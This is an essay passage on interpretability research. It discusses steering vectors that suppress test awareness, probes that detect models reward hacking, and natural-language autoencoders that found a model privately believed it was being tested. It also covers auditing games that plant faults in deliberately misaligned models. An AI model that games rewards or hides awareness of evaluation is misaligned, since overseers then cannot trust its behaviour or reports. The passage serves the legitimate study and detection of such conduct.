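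A steering vector changes a model's behaviour without showing why it changed. The same essay acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether the change comes from suppressing the model's awareness of a test or is a side effect of interfering with its activations. Someone who knew how the model used that awareness could settle the question, so a better map would be useful here even though the first result didn't require one.

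Critics object that measurable tasks reward the wrong thing. A forum reply to the essay, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that the surviving methods will be those that beat simple baselines, whether or not they produce understanding. The risk is real, but a task can require understanding. The essay suggests predicting the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a model from deceiving, or predicting what an ablation will do. Both tasks come close to the requirement that a map make correct predictions on new inputs. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* takes a middle position and proposes judging interpretability both by how well it explains models and by what people can do with the explanations.

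### Success without an explanation

Some of the most useful recent tools are not maps. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model is cheating to get a high score. The probes can monitor models at scale, but they need only a signal that accompanies cheating, and such a signal does not show how the model decides to cheat.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In an automated test with a deliberately misaligned model, agents given these descriptions outperformed the baselines and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. The method also revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it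 was being tested but did not say so.

These descriptions do not divide the network into parts or show how anything in it produces anything else, though they read like explanations. Training rewards a description for preserving enough information to rebuild the activation, but not directly for being true. According to the forum reply, one cannot trace a description to a particular part of the activation, and the describing model can make things up. The auditing results are a good reason to use the tool, but they are little evidence of structural transparency, because the tool could succeed equally well if nobody understood the network's algorithm.

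A correct map may also be useless for a particular job. The counting map of the small exclusive-or network is correct, but it doesn't show which of the two inputs was on, because the hidden neurons do not record that. Failure on one task is therefore weak evidence against a map, though repeated failure on tasks where the map should help is stronger evidence. This is why the DeepMind team gave more weight to its collection of disappointing results than to the test on harmful prompts alone.

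Marks suggests that interpretability is most likely to help where people cannot collect the examples a probe needs. A model might report its estimate of what is true or its estimate of what people believe. The two estimates match whenever people are right, so labels from those people cannot show which one the model is reporting. People could identify it from a map that distinguished the two mechanisms.

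Marks and his colleagues had tried something similar with a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. Without using any examples labelled by gender, they removed the classifier's use of it by switching off features that a person judged irrelevant to the job. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks accepts that this made the task less impressive, but the argument still applies to cases where no list of words would be enough.

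Auditing games also barely test another important use of a map, ruling out faults that nobody has thought of. An examiner can only plant faults that someone has thought of, whereas the physicists at the Large Hadron Collider worried about events nobody had thought to test. An investigator can find a planted fault with a map of the right part of the network, but ruling out other faults requires knowing about the rest. If a map covered a third of a network and every planted fault fell within that third, investigators could find all of them and still not know what was wrong elsewhere.
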